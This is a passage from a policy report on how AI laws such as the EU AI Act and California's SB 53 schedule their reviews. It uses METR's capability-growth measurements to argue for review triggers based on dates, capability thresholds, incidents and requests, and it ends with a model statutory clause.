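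If the threshold stays the same as training runs grow, the extra obligations apply to models that are no longer near the frontier, and the AI Office has more models to supervise. Legislators could have set a new threshold in the omnibus but left the decision to the Commission.

### Three American state laws

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, covers developers of the most powerful AI models. It requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend every year whether and how to update the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

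These definitions determine who has to comply. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and most of the obligations apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The department must consider, among other things, whether a developer could tell before training a model that the law would cover it.

The Californian review is narrower than the European ones, since the department does not have to judge whether the law is working. The attorney general enforces SB 53, so the department has somewhat less of a stake in how many companies the law covers than the Commission has in the AI Act. But the department can only recommend a new definition, which the legislature would have to pass a bill to adopt, whereas the Commission can change its own threshold unless Parliament or the Council objects.

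Colorado's AI law of 2024 regulated AI used in decisions such as hiring and lending, and was due to take effect in February 2026. Governor Jared Polis signed it but asked legislators to revise it before then. A task force reported on possible changes in February 2025, but legislators could not agree on a bill that spring. In August they postponed the law to 30 June 2026, and in 2026 they rewrote it. The pressure for changes came mainly from the governor and from businesses that considered the duties too costly and unclear. The task force could not report on how the law worked in practice because it had not yet taken effect.

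New York's RAISE Act, another law on the most powerful models, also changed early. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it to resemble SB 53 more closely. Under the agreement, a new office in the state's financial regulator would publish annual reports. Like the UK Investigatory Powers Commissioner's annual reports, these could supply evidence for a review of the law but would not themselves review it.

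### What the clauses have in common

| Clause | Trigger | Reviewer | Duty to publish | Duty to respond | If the date is missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, yearly review of the lists | Date | Commission | No | None | No penalty in the clause |
| EU, general review | Date | Commission | Yes | None | No penalty in the clause |
| EU, computing threshold | The Commission's judgement | Commission | Only if it changes the threshold | None, but Parliament or the Council can object | No date to miss |
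| California, definitions | Date | Department of Technology | Report to the legislature | None | No penalty in the clause |

Every clause in the table assigns the review to part of the executive, and in all but one, a date triggers the review. None requires an outside reviewer, although the Commission must take account of the views of Parliament, the Council and others. A serious accident involving AI would not trigger a review under any of the clauses.

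The lack of a duty to respond has different effects in California and the EU. California's legislature can ignore the department's advice, as Canada's Parliament did for years with its committee's recommendations. In the EU, Parliament and the Council normally need a proposal from the Commission before they can legislate, so they may receive a report that identifies a gap but have nothing to vote on. They were able to act on sexual deepfakes only because the omnibus was already before them.

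EU law does offer a remedy for lateness outside Article 112. Parliament, the Council or a member state can sue the Commission in the Court of Justice for failing to act. A successful case would force the Commission to deliver an overdue report, like the American court that gave the FCC a deadline, but it would not make the Commission recommend anything.

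## Designing review triggers for AI law

Australia's online safety reform took 36 months, from the government's announcement of the review in November 2023 to the law's passage on 25 November 2026 (Smalley, *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*, 2026). AI can change a great deal in that time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found that the length of software task AI can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). If that pace held for 36 months, the length would double ten times, or grow about 1,000-fold.

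### What the factor of 1,000 means

Kinniment and colleagues work at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR calls this measure the time horizon and explains the method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks, and METR records how long the successful attempts take. AI agents then try the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to show how an agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 percent. It measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can handle, not how long the agent can work alone.

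Kinniment and colleagues estimate that the best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours. Ten more doublings would take that to about 27,600 hours, or roughly 14 years of full-time work. METR could not time people on tasks that long, so it would need another way to measure such a horizon. The factor of 1,000 illustrates how slow lawmaking is by comparison and is not a forecast.

Small errors in the doubling time also compound over ten doublings. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler reworked METR's earlier analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent. But over 36 months, a change of 10 percent either way would turn the factor of 1,000 into about 550 or 2,200. The same multiple also doesn't always mean the same gain in ability. Fithian analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems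 in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

The bigger limit for legislators is that the measure mostly covers software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks with answers a computer can check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much. METR's latest tests included some tasks that call for judgement. In one, AI models designed new evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with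 data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

Three years is still a long time. Even if the true doubling time were twice as long, the horizon would grow 32-fold during a reform as slow as Australia's.

Advances in AI make some provisions of an AI law go out of date faster than others. A threshold based on computing power, or a list of required safety tests, can be out of date within a year, while a ban on social scoring means much the same however capable the models are. Lawmakers therefore need a quicker way to change the provisions that go out of date fastest than they need for the rest.

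### Four ways to start a review

| Trigger | Possible wording | Who decides that it has been met | A law that uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | "The review begins on 1 March 2030" | Nobody has to | GDPR, Article 97 |
| Measured threshold | "The review begins when a model passes the capability level in Schedule 1" | Whoever runs the test | EU Digital Services Act, to update a number |
| Event | "The review begins within 30 days of a serious incident" | Whoever classifies incidents | Canada's Emergencies Act |
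| Request | "The review begins if the regulator, or a quarter of the members of either house, asks for it in writing" | Nobody, once the request is valid | Australia's law on its security law Monitor, for requests by a committee |

A calendar date leaves less room for argument than any other review trigger, provided the law names the date. Molloy and colleagues criticise a Canadian terrorism law under which some powers expired at the end of "the fifteenth sitting day of Parliament after December 31, 2006", a date few people outside Parliament could have worked out.

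A government can still weaken a review with a fixed date by postponing the rules, which leaves the reviewer little to examine. The EU's omnibus had this effect on the AI Act reviews due in 2028. Setting the review for a fixed period after the rules start to apply would solve that problem, but postponing the rules would then postpone the review too. The clause could combine the two approaches, for example by starting the review 24 months after the main duties apply or on a named date, whichever comes first.

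Scheduling reviews by date ignores what happens between them. If a much more capable model came out a month after a review ended, the next review might be three years away.

A law can require an update when a measured quantity crosses a threshold. The EU's Digital Services Act puts extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about 10 percent of the population. If the population changes by at least 5 percent, the Commission must adjust the 45 million figure. This works well because population figures are public and no platform can influence them.

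The obvious measures for AI are easier to manipulate. Developers count their own computing power, and could stay under a threshold by training several smaller models or using more efficient methods. User numbers depend on whether a "user" is someone with an account or anyone who visits. Rickard wanted to put extra duties on services used by more than 10 percent of Australians, and to let the regulator move services in or out of that group as their reach or risk changed. The Australian Government rejected this because it saw no need for a fixed threshold when its duty of care would apply to every service in proportion to risk.

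A capability test comes closest to measuring what legislators care about, but it can stop working as models improve. In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Six months later it was using new, harder tasks, and the best models had passed 16 hours. If a statute had specified the old tasks, the trigger might have become unusable. A better clause would describe the capability in words and let the testing body replace the tests.

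The results don't have to be exact. ErnestScribbler found that a plausible systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With horizons doubling every 3.6 months, an error that large would set off the trigger about four months early or late, which is acceptable for starting a review but would not be for fining a company.

Access to evidence is a harder problem. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, a measure legislators might well want as a trigger. According to Newsroom America, METR found that AI might be doubling the pace of progress there. But Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers.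 METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions.

That arrangement was voluntary. A statutory trigger would need to give the testing body the right to see the evidence and announce whether a model had passed the threshold. It should also cover unreleased models, since otherwise a developer could postpone the review by delaying a launch.

*A Framework for Conditional Sunset Clauses* (Gangur, 2025) describes expiry clauses that depend on a condition as "more complex and less debated" than those with a fixed date, and classifies them mainly by how much legal certainty they provide. Uncertainty is less of a problem when the condition only triggers a review, because the law stays in force even if people dispute whether the condition has been met.

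An event can trigger a review. Canada's Emergencies Act requires the government to set up an inquiry within 60 days after a declared emergency ends, and the report must reach Parliament within 360 days. This trigger is clear because declaring an emergency is a formal act.

A "serious incident" involving AI would need a definition, such as a death, financial damage above a set amount, or a model acting outside its developer's control. Companies would have an interest in playing down an incident, and so might a regulator that had missed the warning signs. Letting the reviewer classify incidents as well would reduce that risk. The British port powers show why an event trigger could help, since David Miranda's detention revived recommendations that Anderson had already made. But public attention tends to focus on the incident itself, so the review should still cover the whole law.

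An AI law could let legislators trigger a review by request. The independent review of Australia's encryption law began in 2019 at the request of a parliamentary committee, which needed the support of a majority of its members. Germany's constitution sets a lower threshold for general inquiries, requiring the Bundestag to set up a committee of inquiry if a quarter of its members demand one. A similar rule for reviews of AI law would let a minority of legislators start a review that the governing majority doesn't want.

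An opposition could use the power to request a review just to cause trouble, and a regulator could use it to seek wider powers or avoid using it for fear of criticism. Limiting requested reviews to one a year would contain the first problem. None of the cases in earlier sections involved a request by a minority, so this proposal is supported only by argument.

The best design is probably to set a date that guarantees a review and let the other three triggers bring it forward. This recommendation also rests on argument alone, because none of the laws examined here combines all four triggers.

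### The rest of the clause

The UK's Terrorism Prevention and Investigation Measures Act 2011 requires an independent reviewer to report every year, but lets the minister choose the reviewer. The minister must then lay each report before Parliament.

The statute should also set the questions a review must answer. Anderson's 2023 review could examine only topics that the Home Office had selected. Molloy and colleagues warn that if a clause does not specify a focus, the reviewer can avoid controversial subjects. In Western Australia, detailed clauses did not make reviews more punctual, so any benefit would be in the reviews' content. Having a parliamentary committee appoint the reviewer would take that choice away from the minister, but no case in this report shows that it produces better reviews.

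Member states were slow to supply data, which helped delay the EU's reviews. Molloy and colleagues recommend combining review clauses with "monitoring clauses", which require someone to collect data throughout the life of the law.

Frequent reports are not enough if the law does not say what they must contain. During the pandemic, the British government published reports on the Coronavirus Act 2020 every two months. The Equality and Human Rights Commission complained that the reports gave minimal detail and did not cover the effect on equality or human rights.

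The data should also allow a comparison. Governments sometimes test rules on a small scale or for a limited time. In *Experimental Regulations and Regulatory Sandboxes* (2021), legal scholar Sofia Ranchordás argues that poor design makes many of these experiments uninformative. According to the paper, it may be unclear whether the rules or other circumstances produced the results, and the findings may not apply elsewhere.

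If reported incidents fall after an ordinary AI law takes effect, the cause could be the law, better models or less press coverage. A regulator that started counting incidents and companies' costs before the duties applied would at least have a baseline. Legislators could also start the duties at different times for similar groups of companies, which would allow a fairer comparison. That last idea rests on argument alone, and companies that had to comply first might reasonably object.

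Publication rules are among the best-supported parts of a review trigger. The evidence includes the Western Australian review that no minister tabled and the three-month wait for Rickard's report. The reviewer should publish the report, as under Australia's greenhouse reporting law, and any deadline should be in calendar days instead of sitting days.

The long wait for a response to Australia's metadata review shows why a review clause should set the government a deadline to respond. The clause should also require ministers to accept or reject each recommendation and give reasons, because a deadline alone would still allow vague answers, such as "noting" a recommendation.

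There is no evidence here, however, that a duty to answer leads to more amendments.

The FCC cases show that a court can make an agency finish a review. The review clause should therefore specify who may sue if the agency does not finish, so that a court does not have to decide who has that right.

An expiry date is a stronger threat, as Section 702 showed, but it is risky in a law that mainly restricts companies. If an AI safety law expired, developers would be free of their duties, so they would gain from any delay in renewing it. A safer option is to treat a minister's silence as acceptance of any recommendation that the regulator has the power to carry out. None of the review clauses in these cases has such a rule, so they provide no evidence on whether it would work.

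### What a regulator should be able to update

A legislature can reasonably delegate details that depend on technical evidence and go out of date quickly, such as the computing threshold, the choice of capability tests and the information that companies must report. The legislature should still decide what the law is for and how far the state can go, including bans, penalties, powers of inspection and the kinds of business the law covers. The AI Act similarly lets the European Commission amend the list of high-risk uses but leaves changes to the bans to the legislature.

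The objection to letting regulators change technical details is that these changes can be political decisions. If the Commission raised the AI Act's threshold tenfold, some developers would no longer have extra safety duties, without any elected member voting for the change. Companies may also find it easier to influence a regulator's technical consultation than a public debate in parliament.

The usual reply is that legislators can set limits in advance and keep a veto. For example, a law could let the regulator raise or lower a threshold by no more than a factor of ten, and only for stated reasons. Molloy and colleagues describe two British procedures for checking such changes. Under the negative procedure, a change becomes law unless either house objects. Under the affirmative procedure, both houses must approve it. The Australian Government has promised that any rules supporting its duty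 of care will be subject to parliamentary scrutiny.

This reply is only partly convincing, because a vote does not guarantee scrutiny. A House of Commons committee spent 32 minutes debating whether to renew the 2011 terrorism measures for five years. Publishing the regulator's reasons would help outsiders object in time, and the independent reviewer could examine how the regulator had used its powers. The strongest argument for delegation is that, without it, the law often keeps an outdated number that nobody in parliament has reconsidered either.

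Delegating the power to change a number also doesn't ensure that anyone will use it. The AI Act's computing threshold, for example, hasn't changed. The law should require the regulator to decide every year whether to change each number, and to publish its reasons even when it changes nothing.

### The case against frequent reviews

Companies can find it hard to plan when the rules are always under review. A developer might spend a year preparing for one set of tests and then have to start again. Ranchordás (2015), in *Sunset clauses and experimental regulations*, argues that some temporary uncertainty may be necessary for laws to keep up with society, and that this provides more certainty in the long run. Her argument is persuasive for rules that would otherwise become useless, but it does little to help a company that has already paid to comply. A published timetable and limits on how far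 a numerical threshold can move would reduce the cost.

Each review also gives companies another chance to weaken the rules. Colorado passed one of the first comprehensive American sunset laws in 1976, according to the Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*. Supporters hoped that regular reviews would end wasteful programmes, but by the 1990s enthusiasm had faded and several states had repealed or replaced their laws. Molloy and colleagues cite a 1990 survey in which 12 states had given up sunset reviews. The reasons included cost, intensive lobbying, low public participation and fewer agency closures than expected.

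Lobbying was probably heavier in those states than it would be over a review clause, because the agencies could be abolished. But AI developers have more money than most of their critics and hold much of the evidence. Funding the reviewer to commission independent research would help, as would funding groups that cannot afford to take part, though both proposals are based on reasoning rather than evidence.

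A review can also come before there is enough evidence, as the Commission's first reports on the GDPR and the AI Act did. Molloy and colleagues note that the usual interval for a review is three to five years, but they recommend basing it on when useful data will be available.

Finally, legislators get tired of repeated reviews. The Coronavirus Act let the House of Commons vote every six months on whether to keep the Act's temporary powers, and the first debate lasted about an hour and a half. Interest in renewing earlier laws against terrorism was even lower. In 2003, only four members of the House of Lords spoke on renewing powers that included indefinite detention of foreign nationals, and one of them was the minister proposing the renewal. In 2006, only 13 members of the House of Commons attended the first debate on renewing control orders, which restricted terrorism suspects' movements.

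The Better Government Initiative, a British group concerned with the quality of policymaking, argued in 2009 that laws passed in a hurry might need more frequent scrutiny. Much AI legislation may be passed in a hurry.

These objections are strongest against frequent reviews of the whole law and weaker against a narrow yearly check of a few numbers, which needs less evidence and takes little of parliament's time. Germany similarly checks a law's administrative costs one year after adoption. A full review every three years, with no more than one early review in any 12 months, would leave time to collect evidence between reviews.

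### A model clause

The following clause is for a country with a two-chamber parliament. Its schedules would list the data, the capability level and the limits on the regulator's powers.

1. From the day this Act passes, the regulator shall collect the data in Schedule 1 and publish them every year.
2. A parliamentary committee shall appoint an independent reviewer for a single term of six years.
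3. The first review begins 24 months after the main duties apply, and no later than 1 January 2031. Later reviews begin every three years.
4. A review begins early, within one month, if the regulator or the reviewer finds that a model has passed the capability level in Schedule 2 or that a serious incident has occurred. It also begins early if the regulator or a quarter of the members of either house requests it. There may be only one early review in any 12 months.
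5. The reviewer shall examine whether the Act is achieving its purposes, whether it covers the right systems and what it costs, and may examine anything else about its operation. The reviewer may require information from the regulator and from any company the Act covers.
6. The reviewer shall publish a report within six months, leaving out only material that would endanger security or reveal trade secrets, and shall describe what is missing.
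7. Within three months, the minister shall accept or reject each recommendation, with reasons. Within a further five months, the minister shall publish a draft bill for the accepted recommendations that need one.
8. The regulator may change the thresholds, tests and reporting requirements within the limits in Schedule 3. A change takes effect after two months unless either house votes against it. The regulator shall decide every year whether changes are needed and publish its reasons.
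9. If the minister does not answer a recommendation in time, the regulator shall carry it out as far as subsection 8 allows. Any member of either house may ask the High Court to order an answer.

If a serious incident occurred, the timetable would be as follows.

| Month | Step | Time allowed for this step | Time Australia's online safety reform took |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The regulator or reviewer finds that a serious incident has occurred | | |
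| 1 | The review begins | 1 month | |
| 7 | The reviewer publishes the report | 6 months | 11 months from announcement to delivery |
| 10 | The minister answers each recommendation | 3 months | 17 months |
| 12 | The regulator's changes take effect | 2 months | |
| 15 | The minister publishes a draft bill | 5 months from the answer | 5 months |
| 18 | Parliament passes the bill, if it agrees | No limit | Under 3 months |

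At the pace METR currently measures, the time horizon would grow about tenfold before the regulator's changes took effect and 32-fold before Parliament passed the bill. Most of the time saved compared with Australia comes from the minister answering sooner.

Six months is a short time to review a whole law, since Rickard took 11 months. The last step is the least certain because no clause can force a parliament to pass a bill, as Canada's privacy reviews show. If the bill stalled, the regulator's changes would still take effect in month 12, unless either house had voted against them.
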